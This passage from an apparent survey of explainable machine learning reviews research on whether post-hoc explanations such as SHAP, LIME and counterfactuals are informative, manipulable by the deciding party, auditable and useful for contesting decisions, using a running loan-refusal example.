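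Later work has asked when explanations do carry information. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP can answer every such question about a class of models only if the models have no interactions between inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader test, which an explanation passes if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left possible. An explanation that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful but fails this test.

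SHAP values are also uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because deep enough trees can produce the same SHAP values for one applicant but make different decisions about everyone else. The same is true of anchors with exceptions and of counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the nearest. All of these explanations become informative if the user knows that the tree has limited depth. A bank could therefore make an explanation more useful by also disclosing how complex its model is.

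Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, two equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful (match each model's order), stable (stay the same for both models) and complete (allow no ties) all at once. In their credit example, retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed can switch the main reason for a refusal from income to the debt-to-income ratio.

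Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits for discrimination through stand-ins such as postcode are unreliable if they rely on SHAP. This seems too strong when the audit concerns one model that a bank has used. A refused applicant wants to know what that model did, and a feature ranking can describe it faithfully even if another training run would have produced a different ranking. Their finding matters more to a regulator who wants to draw conclusions about the bank's lending methods in general. For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which requires the bank's training data.

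### Rudin's case for giving up on black boxes

If explanations of complex models are this unreliable, perhaps banks and courts shouldn't use models that need them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the first one does.
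2. If it imitated the first model perfectly, nobody would need the first model. So, in Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong", at least somewhere.
3. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People cannot know which cases those are, so they cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it.
4. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may use different inputs to get there.
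5. For tables of meaningful data, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as complex ones.
6. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin illustrates the fourth premise with COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, an explanation such as "high risk because of race" would match the scores but misstate how COMPAS produced them.

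COMPAS also supports the fifth premise. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from one Florida county it was no more accurate than three rules based on age, sex and past offences. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants in a competition to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that most datasets allow many different models of similar accuracy, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. The existence of many similarly accurate models also makes Caraker and colleagues' rankings unstable.

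Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal to require deployers to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be allowed. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

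The claim that interpretable models are "usually about as accurate" allows for exceptions, and a lender with millions of customers may care about a difference that a researcher would consider negligible. It is also almost impossible to prove that no good interpretable model exists, because someone might find one later. The milder proposal doesn't require such proof, and it still shows a regulator what the bank gains from using an opaque model. Interpretable models need checking too, as OxRec showed. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and they cite attention as a case where later research cast doubt on that claim.

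A short list of rules about individual pixels wouldn't explain how a model classifies an image. Rudin instead proposes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The comparisons do determine the answer, but the network also learns what counts as similar, and how it judges similarity remains hard to inspect.

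In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but observes that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would use the language model to read the documents and a separate, readable network of probabilities to do the reasoning. In a benefits case, the claimant could then challenge a particular step. The design is not yet a working system, and Leonelli admits that translating text into the readable network is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the reasoning that follows will be wrong even though every step is readable.

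The first two premises fit LIME well, since it builds a simpler imitation of the model, but they fit explanations that answer narrower questions less well. For example, "With low debt, you would have got the loan" does not imitate the loan model or cover most applicants, but it is exactly true, and one query confirms it. An explanation can be right about everything it includes even if it leaves out nearly everything else.

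Rudin objects that counterfactuals cannot reflect facts outside the bank's database, and that the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another. These are good reasons to doubt that a counterfactual is helpful, but they don't make it false. Jacovi and Goldberg propose establishing for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough, instead of asking whether it is faithful in general, because a counterexample will always turn up. The refused applicant could then receive a few statements about their own file, each of which an outsider has tested on the model that made the decision.

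## Explanations supplied by the party under scrutiny

A bank that explains its own decision chooses which statements to send, even when all of them are true. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable whenever the sender and the recipient want different things.

### Why the provider has a choice

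Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when developers look for faults in their own model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may want to prove discrimination and the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. Most applicants ask for an explanation once and have no way to test it. The bank therefore faces little of the pressure that might keep it honest in repeated dealings, where people stop trusting someone whose explanations turn out to be wrong.

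The next premise is that many explanations fit one decision. LIME describes how the score changes when the applicant's details change slightly, SHAP compares the applicant with other people, and a counterfactual identifies changes that would move the applicant across the cut-off. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single "true internal reason" that could settle which of these is right. Sanity checks can eliminate unreasonable methods, but they can't show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false.

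Other researchers have shown that a provider can also make explanations hide what a model relies on, but the argument does not depend on such deception.

The loan model shows how much freedom the bank has in choosing an explanation. The applicant has a low income and high debt, and scores 0.1. Each row of this table is a correct Shapley calculation for that score, and only the baseline differs.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
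|---|---|---|---|
| Good income, low debt | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Good income, high debt | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All four profiles, equally common | 0.5 on average | −0.225 | −0.175 |

The bank could truthfully report that debt was the whole reason, that income was, or that both counted, depending on the baseline. It could also defend each baseline, since it is reasonable to compare the applicant with people who have similar incomes or with people who have similar debts. But an explanation that gives debt a score of zero will not prompt the applicant to check for a wrong debt on file.

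Bordt and colleagues showed in experiments on standard datasets that real models leave the same freedom to choose among explanations. One model used 12 facts from US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed the most to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

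The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for those patients. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A bank that tried several equally accurate models could keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and a reviewer would struggle to object.

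None of these experiments involves a real bank, so they show that the opportunity exists but don't measure how often anyone takes it. The paper also restricts its conclusion to adversarial contexts. Its authors expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this.

### What an unchecked explanation does

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. It identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to support due process, to respect the people involved as agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to give reasons improves a human decision because the official takes more care and worries about what colleagues and reviewers will think, neither of which applies to a model. The paper concludes that explanations of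 AI decisions serve only the last purpose well, and that making people more willing to accept a decision is dangerous if the explanation may be misleading.

O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of an American lender who thinks that the duty to give reasons for refusals disciplines the people who build the model, because they have to ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" In 1976, the US Senate hoped the duty would discourage discrimination in this way. But developers will feel much less pressure if they can rely on an embarrassing input and choose an explanation that leaves it out.

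### How often the methods disagree

The bank's choice of method can matter because the usual methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, so they compared the top inputs, their order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

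Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations, *E_a* and *E_b*, have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method ranks the reasons for a refusal as debt, income, length of employment and postcode, and another ranks them as income, debt, postcode and length of employment. Both methods count debt and income against the applicant. The first four measures below use the top three inputs, and the last two use all four.

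| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs on both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Inputs on both lists with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Inputs on both lists with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
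| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can look fairly similar or completely different, depending on the measure. Anyone who reports that two methods agree should say which measure they used.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on eight models. One was a neural network that predicted the COMPAS risk group of 4,937 defendants from seven inputs. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that inputs ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other. Feature agreement was higher, but that means little because any two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has more inputs. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs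 of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

The methods agreed in some cases. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of disagreements. Some gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as how recently the method was published, and others preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying in an audit, because an explanation that reveals a strange or discriminatory model is likely to look wrong.

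The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements between explanations. It is based on only the 14 participants who said they encountered the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Measuring faithfulness may not resolve the disagreement, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that the metrics also disagree.

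Newer work has tried to isolate the causes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method, SHAP, to models whose predictions agree, finds that the attributions still differ, and traces the difference to the type of model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how explanations change when developers convert numerical inputs into bands. Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so the paper first measures how much each method's results vary when nothing has changed. For age, the effect of the conversion exceeded this random variation in all six Kernel SHAP tests but only two LIME tests. The conversion changed only 0.8–5.8% of decisions but materially changed most people's SHAP explanations. A developer's choice of how to record age can therefore affect the reasons people receive.

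*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is not a fault, because methods that use different baselines or measure different quantities can't be expected to agree. Only a difference that remains after matching these choices is evidence about the methods' reliability. This objection is fair to the methods, but Bordt and colleagues anticipated it and replied that the differences are exactly their point. An applicant who receives a list headed "main reasons" doesn't know which quantity the bank measured, or that another reasonable choice would have put something else at the top.

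### What an outsider can check

An outsider can at least check whether an explanation is consistent with the bank's decisions. Suppose the bank tells an applicant, "We refuse people with a low income and high debt." If a consumer group finds people who fit this description but got a loan, the explanation is false or incomplete. The group can check this without access to the model if enough customers share their data, decisions and explanations.

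Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many customers it would need. They treat a local explanation as a region *R_x* around the applicant *x*, together with a simple rule *g_x* that is supposed to match the model *f* inside that region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

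Here *E* is the explanation method and *μ* is the population of applicants. The auditor decides how much error to tolerate, then estimates the share of the bank's explanations whose error exceeds that limit.

To do this, the auditor needs other people inside the regions. If an explanation applies to 1% of applicants, a group with 10,000 customers can expect it to cover about 100 of them. If it applies to one applicant in a million, it will probably cover none of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the share of people in the smallest region. With too few cases, any auditing procedure will fail at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations.

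The region an explanation covers can shrink extremely fast as the number of inputs grows. In one artificial example, a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model deserves trust, and that only an auditor with more access could.

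For lending, this is somewhat too pessimistic. The proof concerns worst cases, and according to the paper, anchors on tables with few inputs can be both useful and auditable. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. But that exception helps an auditor little, because this kind of test can't contradict an explanation that makes no definite claim about other people. Even an explanation that passes the test by matching every decision in its region can still mislead people in some other way.

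The result also assumes that auditors cannot choose their cases. An auditor who can submit invented files could create as many as needed inside the applicant's region. Bordt and colleagues think that such an auditor no longer needs the bank's explanations. Anyone who can query the model can test it directly for discrimination, and the bank has no reason to supply an explanation that reveals any.

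Bordt and colleagues are right that auditors looking for discrimination should not let the bank's explanations direct the search. But the tests an auditor would run instead, such as the journalists' gender test in Rotterdam, are often explanation methods themselves. Bordt and colleagues accept that direct tests may resemble explanation methods, and say the important thing is that the examiner designs and runs them. Their objection is therefore to explanations the bank controls.

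Somebody also has to check what the bank told the applicant, because testing a model for bias would not reveal a mismatch like the one in CK's case.

### Taking the choice away from the provider

A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method and baseline before anyone applies. For SHAP, it would have to specify at least:

- whether the method explains the score or only the decision
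- which inputs count as one, such as a credit card's balance and limit
- which people form the baseline
- whether the method changes inputs independently or takes account of the correlations between them
- how many samples the method uses.

If every bank had to use the first baseline in the table above, each would report −0.4 for income and −0.3 for debt in this case. This shared baseline would stop a bank from choosing a different comparison for each case that is awkward to explain, and it would make two banks' explanations easier to compare. This would be true even if, as Bordt and colleagues would argue, the baseline is no more correct than the others.

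American credit rules already partly fix the explanation method, but the two averages they describe can lead to different reasons for the same refusal. A drawback of stricter rules, O'Shaughnessy points out, is that explanation methods change faster than regulations do. Even with a fixed method, the bank can still choose among equally accurate models.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, deal with that freedom by letting the regulator set conditions on the model's explanation. They describe lending as a game between a regulator and a self-interested lender. The lender can build a model too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a simple summary, such as a regression of the scores on a few inputs. It can reject any model whose summary it dislikes. In the version they solve, the lender ends up with this scoring rule:

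$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta^P + r^A(x)$$

The first part weights the inputs in the summary, *x_S*, by *β^P*, which the regulator chooses. The second part, *r^A*, is everything the summary leaves out, and the lender keeps it the way it wants.

Suppose all four profiles in the loan example are equally common and the regulator sees only the average effect of income, which is 0.4. It tells the bank to halve that effect. The bank's best response is to change the scores as follows:

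| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Good income** | 0.8 becomes 0.7 | 0.6 becomes 0.5 |
| **Low income** | 0.5 becomes 0.6 | 0.1 becomes 0.2 |

Income now matters half as much on average, but high debt still lowers the model's output by 0.2 for people with good incomes and 0.4 for people with low ones. If the regulator was mainly worried about how the bank treats debt, income's average effect was the wrong summary to look at.

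Blattner and colleagues distinguish an *agnostic* explainer, which summarises as much of the model's behaviour as possible, from a *targeted* one, which concentrates on the inputs most relevant to the regulator's concern. They tested both on a model trained on credit bureau data, with more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 inputs. The regulator in this test wanted to reduce the difference in approval rates between minority and non-minority applicants.

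| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a very simple model | About 3.5 points |
| Complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | Close to zero |

The very simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. This is evidence against making lenders use simple models, but it doesn't refute Rudin, because a linear regression on a few inputs is a weak example of an interpretable model. An explainable boosting machine might have done much better. According to the theory, requiring simple models can be the better policy only if the regulator's ideal scoring rule is easier to describe simply than the difference between what the lender and the regulator want.

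The result is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' argument, because here the regulator chooses the explanation. But it depends on generous assumptions. The regulator has to know what it is worried about, and the mathematical solution assumes that the regulator knows the relevant patterns in the data as well as the lender does. The result also assumes that the summary accurately describes the model the lender uses. And although a targeted explainer helps a regulator supervise a bank's lending as a whole, it may not help an individual applicant whose file contains an incorrect debt.

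### Proving where an explanation came from

A bank could explain one model while using another, and an applicant who cannot see either would never know. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to prevent this without making the bank publish its model. Their system produces LIME explanations in four steps:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that ties it to one exact set of model weights without revealing them. The bank also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
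2. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number. Together these determine which altered copies of the file LIME will use, so the bank cannot pick a convenient sample.
3. The bank sends its decision, the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

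Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. In one, the bank solves LIME's regression in the ordinary way and proves only that the answer is close to the best possible. Producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. An individual applicant could use such a proof, whereas consistency tests require many people's explanations.

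These times are for neural networks with just two layers of 16 units and explanations based on 300 altered copies of each file. Another version, which first finds the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there, took nearly five minutes per proof. Proofs would probably take longer for lenders with larger models.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it had committed to, but not that LIME describes that model faithfully or would give a stable answer. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could commit to a model built to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. They suggest that proofs about how the bank trained the model could help, but their system doesn't include such proofs.

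Two further gaps matter to applicants. The bank can still choose the settings, though it must do so in advance. And if the applicant's file contains somebody else's debts, the proof will confirm that the explanation is correct even though the decision was based on wrong facts.

### What auditors need to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more than black-box access. They distinguish several levels of access, which would let an auditor of the loan model do different things:

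| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Resubmit the file with a higher income |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | See some values the model calculates on the way to the score |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the system, without copying it | Run TreeSHAP on the bank's computers with the auditor's own baseline |
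| White-box | The whole system | Look inside the model for a step that predicts ethnicity |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and internal test results | Find out why the cut-off is 0.45 |

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model, so an auditor could see every detail of the model without knowing how the bank built it.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough. No auditor can try every input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Rare failures are easy to miss, and an auditor cannot examine the parts of a system separately. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The paper is mainly about AI laboratories, whose outside evaluators mostly had black-box access when it appeared in January 2024. The same problems arise with a lender's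 model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves, which documents cannot guarantee, and they work on any type of model. They also carry fewer risks than handing over the model itself. The two papers don't contradict each other, since black-box access can be necessary for an informative audit without being sufficient.

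Past audits suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the fault. Running the model was enough to measure the effect of gender in Rotterdam. But Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records, and the Dutch inspectorate needed OxRec's published formula, and unlimited queries would not have replaced either.

Companies often object that wider access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues recommend letting auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface, or work in a secure room under legal duties of confidentiality. That would protect the model, but the auditor would still need time and expertise. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with all the code and data, outsiders may be unable in practice to retrain and examine a system built by a large team.

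## Whether explanations help people challenge a decision

Suppose two people apply to the bank with identical files, each showing a low income and high debt. The model gives both a score of 0.1, which the bank reads as a 10% chance of repayment, so it refuses both. Had it lent to them, the first would have defaulted and the second would have repaid. The first applicant needs recourse, while the second needs contestability because the refusal was a mistake. No explanation method can tell them apart, because it uses only the file and the model.

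### Advice that leads to a second refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have mostly worked on recourse and neglected contestability. They say that successful recourse changes the facts as well as the decision. For example, a loan applicant clears a debt, gets the loan and then repays it.

Even a true explanation can fail to help someone challenge a decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules. In one case, a family applying for American public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained only that the assets were too high. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused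 again because of the home.

This was a common problem. Among refusals with several possible reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of these, no change to the facts mentioned would have led to approval. It helped to ask the models to list every rule that applied. Our loan model doesn't have this problem, because improving either income or debt is enough for approval, but a bank that refused anyone with either low income or high debt would have it.

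Recourse can also expire. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that advice based on one model may stop working when the developer updates it.

### What counts as a wrong decision

To say when the second applicant should win, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person:

- The *normatively correct* decision fits what would actually happen. In symbols, *d\**(*i*) = *y*, where *y* is 1 if person *i* would repay and 0 if not.
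- The *epistemically correct* decision fits what the person's true details justify. The bank approves if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with details *x* repays, and *τ* is the bank's cut-off.
- The *actual* decision comes from the model and the bank's records. The bank approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* stands for the recorded details, which may be wrong.

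All three use the bank's own standards. The framework assumes that the bank wants to lend to people who would repay, and that the cut-off reflects how much risk of error the bank accepts. It does not address whether those standards are fair. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that stands by its own principles has a reason to reverse a decision that breaks them.

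If 10% of people with a low income and high debt repay, both refusals are epistemically correct. The second is still normatively incorrect, and even a perfect model would make the same mistake given the same information.

The framework has four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest grounds for reversal. A "similar" person is one whose details lie within a chosen distance of the applicant's.

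| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details justified approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with sound intuitions |
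| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or someone similar | LIME, combined with sound intuitions |

Only the top two levels justify reversing the decision. Nearly every model makes errors on some cases, so the bank can admit to an error on a similar case and still uphold the refusal.

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

People cannot tell from an explanation alone whether a decision was right. To find a mistake, they have to compare the explanation with their own expectations of how lending should work, for example, that nearly identical applicants should generally get the same answer.

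Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. The tree must be wrong about at least one of the two requests, since it seems absurd that asking for more money should help, but the example doesn't show which. Perhaps the tree should have refused both. The example is also extreme, because the researchers picked the closest counterfactual among all refused applicants, and the tree was right only 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

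An artificial example shows where the error can lie. People differ only in their true chance of repaying, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the true chance when that chance is below 0.5, but from 0.5 upwards the estimate falls as the true chance rises.

| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
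| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

The person at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. Their intuition that the two should get the same answer is sound, but the mistake is the other person's approval. (The paper puts this second person at 0.25, whom its own model would narrowly refuse.)

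LIME gives even weaker grounds for challenging a decision. Around 0.60, it would correctly report that the model's estimate falls as the chance of repaying rises, which is backwards. But the model rightly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so its faulty estimates don't lead to wrong decisions there.

The argument is less convincing for Anchors. The applicant's intuition is that certain facts, such as substantial savings, are enough for approval, while the anchor names facts that were enough for the refusal. If the applicant's rule is sound and covers the applicant, the refusal itself is wrong, not just the decision in a similar case. The paper avoids this result only by choosing a person the rule doesn't cover. This does little to defend Anchors, though, because an applicant with such a rule could prove the mistake with the refusal letter alone.

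### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models make different predictions about the same person.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying choices such as the random seed, and 30 would approve the second applicant while 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The general estimate of this minimum is

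$$\hat\theta = \min\{\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share of models that refuse}\}$$

This figure measures how unreliable the bank's process is for this applicant, but it doesn't show whether the models that refused or those that approved were wrong. It therefore doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, every model that refused was right, including the one the bank used.

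*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) supports giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt when similarly accurate models disagree. It finds that using the lowest risk score from a set of such models for each prisoner is an effective remedy for arbitrariness. In its data, the models also agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

If a general rule required banks to approve anyone whom at least one of their models would approve, a bank that trained more models would have to approve more people. If each model independently had a 10% chance of approving a certain applicant, the chance that at least one of 20 models would approve is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real models trained on the same data are far from independent, so the effect would be smaller, but the bank would still be lowering its cut-off without deciding to. Disagreement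 between models also casts doubt on approvals, which nobody appeals.

The right response also depends on why the models disagree. If their scores all lie between 0.44 and 0.46, the applicant is a borderline case, and approving them costs the bank little. If the scores range from 0.1 to 0.8, the bank doesn't know enough about this person and should find out more before deciding. Leniency makes most sense where a wrong accusation does far more harm than a missed offence, as when a school accuses a student of cheating, but a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. So disagreement is a good reason to review any refusal, but only sometimes a reason to reverse it.

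Applicants can't discover the disagreement, because only the bank can train the other models. The bank could also choose only models that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want it to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's details. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests ways to measure how much models disagree about an individual, which providers could report under the Act's accuracy provisions.

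### Wrong data and missing facts

Applicants have the strongest case when the data about them are wrong. Suppose the second applicant's file lists a debt that they have already repaid. Since low debt is enough for approval, they need only prove the repayment and have the bank run the model again. To reject the challenge, the bank would have to argue that its own model is unreliable.

For this to work, people need to see the data the bank used about them. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to have *what-if access*, which would let them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. This would show whether a correction changes the decision. If the score stayed below the cut-off, the file would still need correcting, but the refusal would stand.

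The third kind of evidence, *overruling evidence*, concerns facts the model never considered. The second applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The refusal was correct given the file, but may be wrong once the bank knows about the contract. In the paper's example, a student accused of cheating produces drafts and a version history of the essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence doesn't make decisions wrong more often on average, as long as the decision-maker uses all of it perfectly. This is a good argument for letting people submit new facts, but the bank can't use it to work out how much a job contract should count, because the bank's model has no input for one. Applicants will also mention only the facts that help them. A loan officer has to judge how much those facts should count, and the outcome may depend on how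 well the applicant argues.

According to the paper, the GDPR's right to contest arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. It acknowledges that providing this evidence would be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but questions whether organisations should automate decisions at all if they can't support people who contest them.

### The case for explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought in 2017 that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions by showing them which facts had mattered. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) made the broader moral argument that people have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in being able to speak up for themselves on an informed basis, which includes contesting decisions.

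Critics object that requiring explanations holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactual explanations seem to answer both objections because they are easy to produce and understand. They then test this defence on several kinds of mistake.

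Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an applicant learns "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", that may be enough to demand a review. The applicant doesn't need an intuition about where the model is accurate, so the objections of Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave ethical grounds aside, don't apply. But counterfactuals can miss discrimination unless someone tests the right combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

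A counterfactual explanation can help someone find an error in their recorded data, but only if it happens to mention the incorrect fact. Huang and Grote conclude that it is simpler and safer for the bank to ask people to confirm their records.

A generally accurate model can also be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. A counterfactual that mentions his diet would give him grounds to object, but only if he knew enough medicine to see why.

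Much of the disagreement between the two papers arises because they judge explanations by different standards. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. The case of the German applicant whom the model would have accepted for a slightly larger loan fails the second test but could well pass the first. Since most people would get a reversal through a review, the lower standard seems fairer. But meeting it helps little if the reviewer simply runs the same model again.

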